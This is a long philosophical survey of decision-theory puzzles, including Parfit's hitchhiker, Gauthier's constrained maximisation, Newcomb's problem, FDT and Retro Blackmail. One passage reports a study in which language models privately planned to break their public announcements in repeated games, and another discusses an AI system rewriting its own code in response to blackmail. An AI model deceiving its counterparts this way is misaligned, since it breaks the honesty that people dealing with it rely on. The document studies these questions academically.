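Parfit (2001) objects to comparing an agent's outcome with how he would have fared without the disposition. He imagines that becoming someone who ignores threats saved his life some time ago. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Ignoring the threat will kill him, but he will still have done better than if he had never acquired the disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut. He has already received that benefit and cannot lose it by giving in, so it is hard to see why it should be a reason to die.

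### Resolve and outside constraint

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also allows an agent to drink the toxin. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, reports that McClennen thought the main defect of standard theory was that it has agents consider only the options ahead of them. A resolute agent also considers the plan it has adopted, and can carry it out without physical restraints, fines or new desires. McClennen treats the toxin puzzle as a problem of coordination between an earlier and a later self. Both selves do well if they cooperate, because the later self has the million as well as the illness, whereas selves who can't cooperate get nothing.

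A failed threat is different, because the later self has received nothing in return for its cooperation. If resolute choice is rational only when both selves gain, it gives the attacked nation no reason to retaliate, so the nation can't use it to make a sincere threat. If resolute choice is rational whenever the plan was good when it was adopted, the nation should retaliate, which is the same unattractive result as in Gauthier's 1984 view.

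Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, counts McClennen's theory among those that treat a decision as a tool for managing one's later self. He objects that such theories make decisions too much like precommitment devices, which work by adding an incentive unrelated to the merits of the act. On his own account, a past decision gives an agent reason to act without deliberating again only if the agent is justified in believing that new deliberation would reach the same conclusion. Someone deciding whether to drink the toxin or launch the missiles has no such justification.

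Defenders of the orthodox view would say that the agent needs what Verbeek calls external commitment, which secures the later act without relying on the agent's judgement at the time. The nation could build a machine that retaliates automatically. If deterrence failed, the machine would fire and do the same 100 units of extra harm, but nobody would have to argue that firing was a good idea. The builders would have to defend only their decision to build it, and that decision would have to take the possible massacre into account. In the toxin case the contract forbids all such devices, so the orthodox agent doesn't get the million.

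The dispute is still open. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022) surveys two main defences of resoluteness. One holds that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision, and the other that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one would rather not do. If either succeeds, Andreou suggests, using a precommitment device may be needlessly roundabout, because rational agents could carry out their plans without one. Her main examples involve cooperation and self-control, where sticking to the plan brings a benefit. Both defences are weaker when a threat has failed, because the attack is an obvious reason to reconsider and the way of deliberating has just led to disaster.

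Andreou also questions the contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. She suggests that the verdicts conflict only if we judge one as a whole and the other moment by moment. Gauthier could accept this and judge both as wholes, so that drinking the toxin is part of a course of action that made the agent rich. But a leader deciding whether to retaliate can affect only what happens next, which is a strong reason to judge the launch by its future effects.

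## Parfit's hitchhiker: a promise to someone who can read you

Something as common as a promise can raise the same difficulty as the toxin. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver there and offers a large reward for a lift, but he has no money with him and can't pay until they reach his home. He is a hopeless liar, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he would break his promise, because paying the reward once he is home would be worse for him. The driver can see that he knows this, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

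The hitchhiker can't decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home. Parfit thinks nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do, and the person trying to intend to drink the toxin is stuck for the same reason. In the hitchhiker's case, though, the predictor is an ordinary driver looking at a stranger's face.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a later version with higher stakes. The hitchhiker will die if nobody helps her, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver charges $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

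### In the desert and in town

A causal decision theorist who has reached town refuses to pay, because she considers only what paying would cause. She is already safe and the driver can't make her pay, so paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, even though she leaves the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem when she can't see into the second box. She already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she was $1,000 poorer.

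In the desert, both would have wanted a way to bind themselves. Count death as 0 and a free rescue as 1,000,000. A hitchhiker who won't pay gets a lift only if the driver misjudges her, which happens 1% of the time, so she expects 10,000. If she could show the driver an enforceable contract to pay, she would be sure of a lift and end up with 999,000. She should sign even if the lawyer charges 900,000. Between the desert and the town, her preferences don't change, and she learns only that the driver picked her up. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) blames the way both theories update on what the agent has just seen.

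Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the glass boxes pose the same problem. Arriving in town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the thousand behind. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the descriptions sway people, because one story dwells on money in a box and the other on dying in a desert. They also mention that cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. This makes the two cases differ in substance, because gratitude is an ordinary reason to pay. A hitchhiker who would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame for cheating would pay under any of these theories, so the puzzle concerns a hitchhiker who would feel less.

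Yudkowsky and Soares also think she should pay. An agent using FDT treats the driver's judgement as depending on what its own decision procedure would do in town, so it pays without a contract. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had precommitted. Parfit accepts that the hitchhiker has excellent reason to bind herself but denies that this makes it rational to pay.

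### How accurate the driver has to be

Suppose the driver reads people correctly with probability p. A payer gets a lift when the driver reads her correctly, and a non-payer gets one when the driver makes a mistake:

payer: p × 999,000

non-payer: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

The payer does better if 999,000p is greater than 1,000,000(1 − p), which means p must be above 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003, so the driver only has to be slightly more accurate than chance. At 70% accuracy, the payer expects 699,300 and the non-payer 300,000.

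The threshold is this low only because the fare is tiny compared with a life. If rescue is worth V and the fare is c, then p must exceed

V / (2V − c)

The threshold rises to 0.67 with a fare of 500,000 and to 0.91 with a fare of 900,000. When keeping a promise uses up nearly all the benefit of making it, being trustworthy is worthwhile only if others are very good at recognising who is trustworthy.

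### Rational irrationality

Parfit uses the desert case to test what he calls the Self-interest Theory. Under it, each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. The theory appears to fail by its own standard, because a man who always follows it spends the night in the desert.

Parfit thinks this is a misreading. The theory does count being never self-denying as the most rational disposition, but it holds that people should aim for a good life, and being rational is at most part of that or a means to it. If the hitchhiker can make himself trustworthy, the theory implies that he should, and that it would be irrational not to. If he could change and doesn't, the fault is his. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after rejecting his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate.

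The hitchhiker who does change will later pay, and Parfit thinks that paying will be irrational. He uses the example of Kate, a writer who believes that only happiness matters to her own good, to show how someone might live with this. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, and it often drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She thinks it irrational to work that hard. But with a weaker desire she would find writing boring, which would be worse for her, so it would also be irrational to get rid of the desire. She can call some of her acts irrational without calling herself irrational, and accept them as the result of a motive worth having.

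Parfit argues that an act can be irrational even if it was rational to acquire the motive behind it and would be irrational to lose that motive. His example is a man who takes a drug that makes him insane in order to defeat an armed robber. While the robber is in the house, it would be a mistake for the man to regain his sanity, yet what he does on the drug is still crazy. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". His view implies that some people can't avoid acting irrationally. The hitchhiker will do so either in the desert, by failing to become trustworthy, or at home, by paying. Parfit doesn't think this counts against the theory, because any plausible theory has to say something similar about the robbery.

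### Constrained maximisation

Gauthier thinks that paying is rational. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) begins by distinguishing two kinds of choice. Suppose Jane wants to go to Ann's party only if Brian stays away. If Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane only has to estimate how likely his father is to need him. Gauthier calls her choice "parametric", because it doesn't affect what she is trying to predict. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane does, each has to guess what the other will choose, and the other's choice depends on a similar guess. Gauthier calls this "strategic". He argues that simply maximising works well for parametric choices but is self-defeating in strategic ones, where maximisers get less of what they want than some other people do.

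His alternative is constrained maximisation. As Darwall (2022) explains it, the agent keeps mutually beneficial agreements in a prisoner's dilemma and maximises its own utility everywhere else. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Gauthier claims that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, which is a stronger claim than saying people would benefit from believing it. Constrained maximisers cooperate selectively. As MacIntosh summarises the view in *Two Gauthiers?*, the agent acquires a disposition to act morally towards people who have the same disposition, and it is then rational to act on it.

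This requires people to be able to recognise one another. Suppose both sides get 7 if they keep an agreement and 4 if they break it, and that when only one breaks it, the cheat gets 10 and the victim 1. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and f the chance that a cheat fools one of them. Recognition gains a constrained maximiser 3 units, being fooled costs it 3, and fooling someone gains a cheat 6. Constrained maximisers therefore do better on average if

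3rm − 3(1 − r)f > 6rf

which simplifies to m/f > 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them. If they make up only a tenth, they must do so more than eleven times as often.

Gauthier's argument depends on people being "translucent", meaning that others can often, though not always, see what they intend. Parfit had objected that it would be most profitable to look trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, and Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this. But according to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others. He suggested instead that being able to promise sincerely is worth more than the forgone chances to cheat. Parfit asks what someone who could get away with insincerity would gain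 from being sincere. It is hard to think of anything except a good conscience, so Gauthier does seem to need his earlier claim.

Parfit's further objection, which he credits to Shelly Kagan, applies even if nobody can lie. Gauthier originally started from the Self-interest Theory and argued that it is rational for people to switch to constrained maximisation because they do better by accepting it. But the two theories conflict, so if the Self-interest Theory is true, constrained maximisation is false, and if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends. A defender of Gauthier might answer that the Self-interest Theory is right about parametric choices, including the choice of a disposition, while constrained maximisation is right about strategic ones. This escapes the dilemma but doesn't obviously help the hitchhiker. By the time the hitchhiker is home, the driver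 has already chosen, so whether to pay looks like a parametric choice.

Gauthier later argued for his view without starting from the Self-interest Theory. Parfit takes him to claim that people who accept the view will be better off, and replies that a useful belief can still be false. For example, a demon might reward people for believing that only people who are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie act rationally. Gauthier admits that such a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

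Gauthier also argues that one can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition to pay. The hitchhiker gets home because the driver judges him trustworthy, and the payment is an unwelcome side effect. This reply is less convincing when the driver reads people very well. If she never makes a mistake, only people who pay get home. Supporters of FDT take this connection as a reason to pay. Parfit can agree that it explains why payers get home and still point out that the hitchhiker has nothing left to gain from paying once the payment is due.

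Gauthier also has to say when a disposition must be beneficial for acting on it to be rational. Parfit's example of the man with the coconut, who will die if he goes on ignoring threats, suggests that past benefits aren't enough and that the disposition must still be worth having now. It would then be rational for the man to hand over the coconut, but it would also be rational for the hitchhiker to keep his money, which is a problem for Gauthier. Trustworthiness helped the hitchhiker while he was negotiating, but once he is home he would be better off losing it just long enough to break his promise, unless he was negotiating with someone else at the time.

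The robbery causes more trouble for Gauthier's view. He accepts that the drugged man's acts are rational, and notes that they help to convince the robber that threats are useless. So Parfit changes the story to one in which the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man no longer needs to prove that he is mad, but he burns his manuscripts anyway, and his reason is that he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this is still rational, because it results from a disposition that is worth having. That conclusion is very hard to believe, which suggests that an act doesn't become rational merely by coming from a useful disposition.

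Gauthier changed his position again in his later essays. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rational Deliberation*, a review of his selected writings, he came to think that a theory based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality should replace the orthodox one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Leaving the hitchhiker in the desert is not Pareto-optimal, because both parties prefer a paid rescue. But an unpaid rescue is, since the driver could gain only at the hitchhiker's expense, so any reason to pay would have to come from the cooperative part of the theory.

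### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated populations of agents to see which decision theory would spread, using two glass boxes in place of the hitchhiker. The simulation started with 3,000 agents, half using CDT and half FDT, and each agent faced a predictor 100 times per generation. One box held 1,000, and the other held 10,000 if the predictor filled it. After each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% switched to a randomly chosen type.

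With a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent can expect 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per round, and a CDT agent 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT spread so fast that starting with only CDT agents led to the same population after 200 generations. Topper then ran the simulation six times with random rewards and random accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of these runs, where the lowest predictor accuracy was 68.9%. FDT gains an advantage under the same condition as in the hitchhiker case, with the larger reward in place of V and the smaller in place of c. Below that threshold, FDT agents also take both boxes, so the two types do equally well.

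Topper also had 10,000 agents meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and the other got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT agents would, a third always cooperated, and a third used FDT. Each received a signal about its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time, and FDT agents cooperated only when the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, the expected payoff per round was 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. When the signals were 60% accurate, FDT agents never cooperated and had no advantage over defectors, but accuracy of about 65% was enough for FDT agents to dominate eventually.

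FDT agents also won when they started as a small minority, largely because of the mutation rule. While they were rare, they defected like the CDT agents and earned no more. The rule's random switching gradually evened out the numbers until FDT agents were common enough to start cooperating with each other. Without mutation, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

The model also leaves out the agent Parfit worried about, who looks trustworthy and cheats. No agent in the simulation can send the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent and then defect. Such an impostor would average 9.4 against an FDT agent, compared with 6.7 for another FDT agent, so it should spread until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal. The results also don't show that leaving the thousand behind is rational. A simple agent that always left it behind, without any decision theory, would have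 done just as well against the 99% accurate predictor. Parfit could accept all the simulation's results, because he already agrees that people benefit from being trustworthy.

### Why resolve is not enough

Suppose a hitchhiker has firmly resolved to pay and will certainly do so, but the driver can't tell. He picks up 90% of strangers, whatever they are like. She can expect 0.9 × 999,000 = 899,100, while someone who intends to cheat can expect 900,000. Her resolve costs her 900 on average and gains her nothing. If the driver picks up payers with probability a and cheats with probability b, being a payer is worthwhile only when

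999,000a > 1,000,000b

so payers must get lifts at least slightly more often than cheats do. An honest person with a shifty manner may get fewer.

The driver has to predict what the hitchhiker will do, as well as judge whether she means what she says. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she is clever enough to foresee what she will do in town, but a naive causal decision theorist might sincerely expect to pay, pass the lie detector, and then change her mind at the cash machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* raises a similar doubt about players whose intentions are completely visible, asking why anyone should expect them to carry out an intention when they would gain by ignoring it. Such players may do better if they can adopt rules of action they cannot revoke.

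With language models, researchers can compare what an agent promises with what it privately plans. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six repeated games. In each round, a model formed a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. Models that broke their announcements had usually planned to do so, and under the conditions with the most deception this was true in more than 90% of cases. Someone who could read the plans would have caught most of these lies in advance. A model's record in other games would have helped much less, because the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated an announcement as a binding commitment and others as cheap talk, and the resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

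## Newcomb's problem: why a causal decision theorist would rebuild itself

Newcomb's problem keeps the prediction from the hitchhiker's bargain but removes the promise, so the agent has nobody to betray. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. It is the game with the glass boxes, except that the second box is opaque. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, forecast that the agent would take only that box.

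An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box (one-boxing), because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. She expects $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she took both. A causal decision theorist takes both (two-boxing). If p is his confidence that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so he prefers both whatever p is. He knows he will probably go home with $1,000.

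Nozick thought people would disagree only if the predictor was almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if she was right 60% of the time. Neal (2026) doubts this in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and points out that the evidential argument for one-boxing works as long as the predictor, like the hitchhiker's driver, does slightly better than chance, with an accuracy above 50.05%.

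### What binding is worth, and when

Suppose the causal decision theorist hears about the game before the predictor examines him. He can see that he will take both boxes and that she will probably foresee it. A device that forced him to take one box would cause her to forecast one-boxing and raise his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so he should pay up to $979,000 for it. Once she has made her forecast, the device can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and would stop him from taking the other $1,000, so he would pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

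A causal decision theorist wouldn't bind himself to every act that goes with good outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion. A causal decision theorist smokes, and would turn down a device that stopped him, since it wouldn't change whether he has the lesion. But he would accept a device that made him take one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to what he is going to do.

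### Son of CDT

An agent that can rewrite its own code can bind itself without buying a device. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a self-modifying program that uses CDT and will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, the program can predict that if it rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too and each will get 2, so it makes the change. If it is copied before it can do this, it regards the copy's choice as independent of its own. Each program then expects to lose by becoming a cooperator, so neither rewrites itself. They both defect and get 1, although their preferences are the same as before.

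According to Soares and Fallenstein, if such a program could adopt any decision rule, it would choose to always do what would have been best as judged by causal effects from the moment of the rewrite. People who work on this problem call the resulting agent "Son of CDT". Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT* explains that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the rewritten agent, but both if she examined the original agent and worked out what it would turn itself into. Any further agents it builds will also treat the moment of the rewrite as special.

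This exception makes sense to the agent doing the rewriting. At that moment, it treats every forecast already made as fixed, so a successor that one-boxed in response to an old forecast would just be giving up $1,000. For the same reason, no binding device can help a causal decision theorist if the predictor made her forecast before he was born, perhaps based on his parents or a design document, a case that Meacham discusses. Such an agent can expect to be poor all his life and will never see anything to gain by changing.

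### Retro Blackmail

An agent that does badly only against old predictions can remain vulnerable even as it faces fewer of them, because anyone who has a copy of its original code can make a new prediction from the old evidence. Soares and Fallenstein show how someone might exploit this in a case they call Retro Blackmail.

A wealthy AI system starts out using CDT, and a researcher has its original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million to deactivate it. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He knows this, and studies the original code to predict whether it will do so.

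If the system's original code will lead it to rewrite itself, the researcher will foresee this and not release the virus, and the system will lose nothing. But the system reasons that his forecast depends on the copy of the code he already has, which it can't now affect. If he has forecast that it will rewrite itself, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite is unnecessary. If he has forecast that it won't, the virus is coming, and the rewrite would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. Either way the rewrite does no good, so the system stays as it is. The researcher foresees this too, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

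If the system is certain the virus is coming, it should even be willing to pay $49 million to stop somebody from installing the patch, because the patch would cost it $50 million. Offering the patch before the researcher gets the code doesn't help either. The original code has existed for as long as the system has, so the system never believes it can influence what that code would do. Only the programmers could have fixed this, by writing different code.

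Choosing whole policies in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Soares and Fallenstein find that a version of CDT that does this still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the code the researcher analyses as a separate agent. They conclude that an agent must also recognise that its own choice and the choice it would make in the researcher's analysis are the same. UDT and FDT both combine this idea with choosing policies.

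### Functional decision theory

FDT has an agent choose the output of its decision procedure rather than a physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this procedure as a fixed mathematical function, a set of rules that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. If F is the function and Obs is what the agent has observed, the agent chooses the act d that maximises

E[U | do(F(Obs) = d)]

This formula differs from the one for CDT in two ways. First, the "do" now sets the function's output, so it changes what happens wherever anyone computes the function, including in a predictor's model of the agent. Second, Obs appears only as an input to the function. The agent's observations determine which output it is choosing, but it still counts the effects of that output in situations those observations rule out.

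Yudkowsky and Soares say that two things "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the world computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly will too. An accurate predictor is like the second calculator. When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which the predictor probably foresaw this, so it takes only one. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute anything about its choice. In a prisoner's dilemma against its copy, it cooperates. In Retro Blackmail, it refuses to pay because it treats the researcher's forecast as depending on its decision.

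Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) think an FDT agent has no need to rebuild itself. A causal decision theorist rebuilds itself so that predictors will expect it to do something it wouldn't otherwise do. An FDT agent already takes their expectations into account, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's words it can "adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". This works whether the predictor examined the agent yesterday or before it was switched on.

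The theory depends on saying what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, which is much harder than saying what would happen if someone pressed a different button. The sum of 6288 and 1048 couldn't have been anything but 7336, and a deterministic program couldn't have returned anything other than what it returns. Soares and Fallenstein admitted in 2014 that nobody had a fully satisfactory way to reason about such counterfactuals. It is also unclear how closely a predictor's rough mental picture must resemble the agent's procedure to count as computing the same function. The verdicts in Newcomb's problem and Retro Blackmail are clear only because, in both stories, the prediction tracks the choice by stipulation.

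### Whether needing to be bound is a defect

When someone points out that one-boxers get rich, causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, just as someone could reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical rule does badly nearly everywhere else, and that Newcomb's predictor rewards everyone she expects to take one box, however they reach that decision.

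The defence of the standard theories that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne developed for Eve and her apple would also cover much of this. Meacham states this defence as the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

Meacham points out that the Binding Principle helps EDT more than CDT. Causal decision theorists often answer the objection that they end up poor by citing cases in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer. In one, by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she will win, an evidential decision theorist would rather win $2 than $1, and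 if she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series, while a causal decision theorist bets on the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. But if the evidential decision theorist can bind herself before hearing any predictions, she will bet on the Yankees too, so under the Binding Principle her losses don't count against EDT. Binding can't help the causal decision theorist whose predictor made her forecast before he was born, so his losses still count against CDT.

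Meacham rejects the principle anyway, and compares it to an older excuse for causal decision theory. A man has to choose between going to Damascus and going to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people very well, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to visit. If he is a causal decision theorist, he has reason to prefer the other city as soon as he settles on one. Some philosophers have replied that he would be fine if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham answers that a man with such a coin has a different problem. In a variation, the man starts halfway between the cities, five hours before nightfall, and keeps turning round, though he can foresee that he will waste four hours wandering in the desert. He would bind himself to one city if he could, but it's hard to see how this excuses a theory that has him wander when he can't.

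Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, ranks complete strategies by the beliefs and utilities the agent started with:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here ic is the agent's initial confidence in each way w the world might be, given that it follows strategy S, and iu is its initial utility for w. The agent takes the action that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. Meacham admits that this also has odd results. For example, the drinker should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober, even though she believes she will probably drink. It is also unclear which beliefs count as initial. An agent's literal first beliefs seem arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs it ought to have with no evidence. The formula has causal and evidential versions. An agent using the causal version should still pay in Retro Blackmail, because even a complete strategy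 doesn't cause the original code to be what it is.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz has some sympathy with the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. But he thinks an agent that has done so has become an automaton carrying out a plan. It doesn't decide to take one box, so its behaviour doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational choice. He also doubts that it would be wise to turn oneself into a one-boxer just in case. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she has worked out that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, which gives committed two-boxers $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers $1,000.

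If both predictors are 99% accurate, a one-boxer expects $990,000 in Newcomb's problem and $11,000 in the Revenge, while a two-boxer expects $11,000 and $991,000. Being a one-boxer is therefore better only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz uses the case against FDT, whose supporters say that it generally does better than its rivals. But an FDT agent can do the same calculation, and by the formula above, it should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it thinks the Revenge is more likely. The case shows that one-boxing isn't the best disposition in every world, which is a weaker conclusion than Schwarz wants.

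One of Schwarz's readers objected that the two games aren't equally far-fetched, because people judge each other's characters all the time and reward the trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other. The reply is good because people with these concerns, such as a hitchhiker who would be ashamed to cheat, may keep their promises under any decision theory.

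A causal decision theorist could also deny that its later choices ought to match its earlier plans. Schwarz defends this view in another piece, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, using a puzzle of Arif Ahmed's. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent bets on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, the agent takes one box and bets that the forecast was right, expecting about $125. Yet it knows that taking both boxes and betting the other way would leave it $50 better off whatever the forecast was. Schwarz sees nothing wrong with this, because an agent controls only its present choice and has to treat its later choices like those of another person. That may be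 true of people, but it is less convincing for a program that can edit the code its later self will run.

### An agent that might be the simulation

Some philosophers think a causal decision theorist can take one box without any binding. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent. The simulation would have the same thoughts as the real agent, so neither could tell which it was. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. When the two possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing comes out ahead by

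0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and this is purely a matter of causal effects. The argument assumes that the simulation cares what the real agent wins. If it cares only about its own short existence, its choice makes no difference to it, and the agent should choose as if it were real and take both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being that isn't even sure it is a simulation.

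Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this argument extends. If the predictor is right 75% of the time, the agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. The agent then has to decide how likely it is to be the simulation. One view gives heads and tails equal weight and splits the weight for tails between the real agent and the simulation, for a probability of 1/4. Another gives equal weight to each agent that might exist, for a probability of 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff in both cases, by $249,250 at 1/4 and about $332,667 at 1/3.

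Cooper and colleagues prove a general result for agents that reason in the second way. If a predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the agent can hold beliefs about where it is that make CDT permit the policy that looked best in advance. That is, an agent that expects to follow the policy has no causal reason to depart from it. This holds even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate anyone.

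However, CDT may also permit much worse policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice with no memory of the first time and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion and copying the majority five times out of six. Since that makes six simulations, Dorothea gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being the real one. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her, and CDT permits it. But CDT also permits her to defect every time, which is worth about 2.08, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst possible policy. An agent that had bound itself in advance wouldn't end up with that policy.

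The result also doesn't cover predictors whose behaviour jumps. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if the agent chooses at random, so an agent certain to take one box gets the million, while one that is 99.9% likely to do so gets nothing. Cooper and colleagues show that in some cases with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will make CDT permit the best policy. The same is true of some cases in which the choices of the agent's counterparts aren't independent.

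Neal uses the simulation argument to defend CDT. He thinks only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could be right nearly every time, and that CDT favours one-boxing against such a predictor. Any predictor we could build today would instead sort people into categories. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose descendants differ in their churches, reading and perhaps views on Newcomb's problem. A predictor might be right 80% of the time by looking at church records or bowling scores. Neal argues that people in this town should take both boxes, for the same reason people in the lesion world should smoke. If they knew exactly how their upbringing was connected to the forecast, they would see no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, so not knowing the details shouldn't change their minds.

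A binding device would also be useless in Neal's town. If the predictor bases her forecast on bowling scores, a contract to take one box won't change it, so nobody should pay $979,000 for one. An FDT agent wouldn't obviously disagree with Neal, because a bowling score, like a lesion, doesn't compute anyone's decision. FDT and Neal's version of CDT may therefore recommend the same choices in both kinds of case, for different reasons.

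Neal limits his conclusions to humans and says the right choice for an AI might be different. A predictor could simulate an AI perfectly by running an exact copy in the same artificial environment. This could matter in Retro Blackmail. If the researcher makes his forecast by running the original code, the system might be the simulated copy. In that case, installing the patch would save the real system $100 million. If the system is the real one, the patch costs it at most $50 million. If it is equally likely to be either, it should install the patch. But if the researcher only reads the code and reasons about it, the system has less reason to think it might be inside his analysis.

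### People who think an AI has predicted them

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered studies, with 1,305 participants, of how people choose when they believe an AI has already predicted their choice. No AI made any predictions. The main task was a small Newcomb's problem with real money. Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 if the AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The researchers didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was.

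In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had filled it, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had. In the second study, which had 601 participants, some of those in the AI groups first answered eight rounds of personal questions from a chatbot, which then told them it now knew what they would do. This made little difference, as 42.0% of them took one box, compared with 45.0% of those who had only read that an AI was involved. With a random generator, 15.3% did. Across both studies, the AI story multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39.

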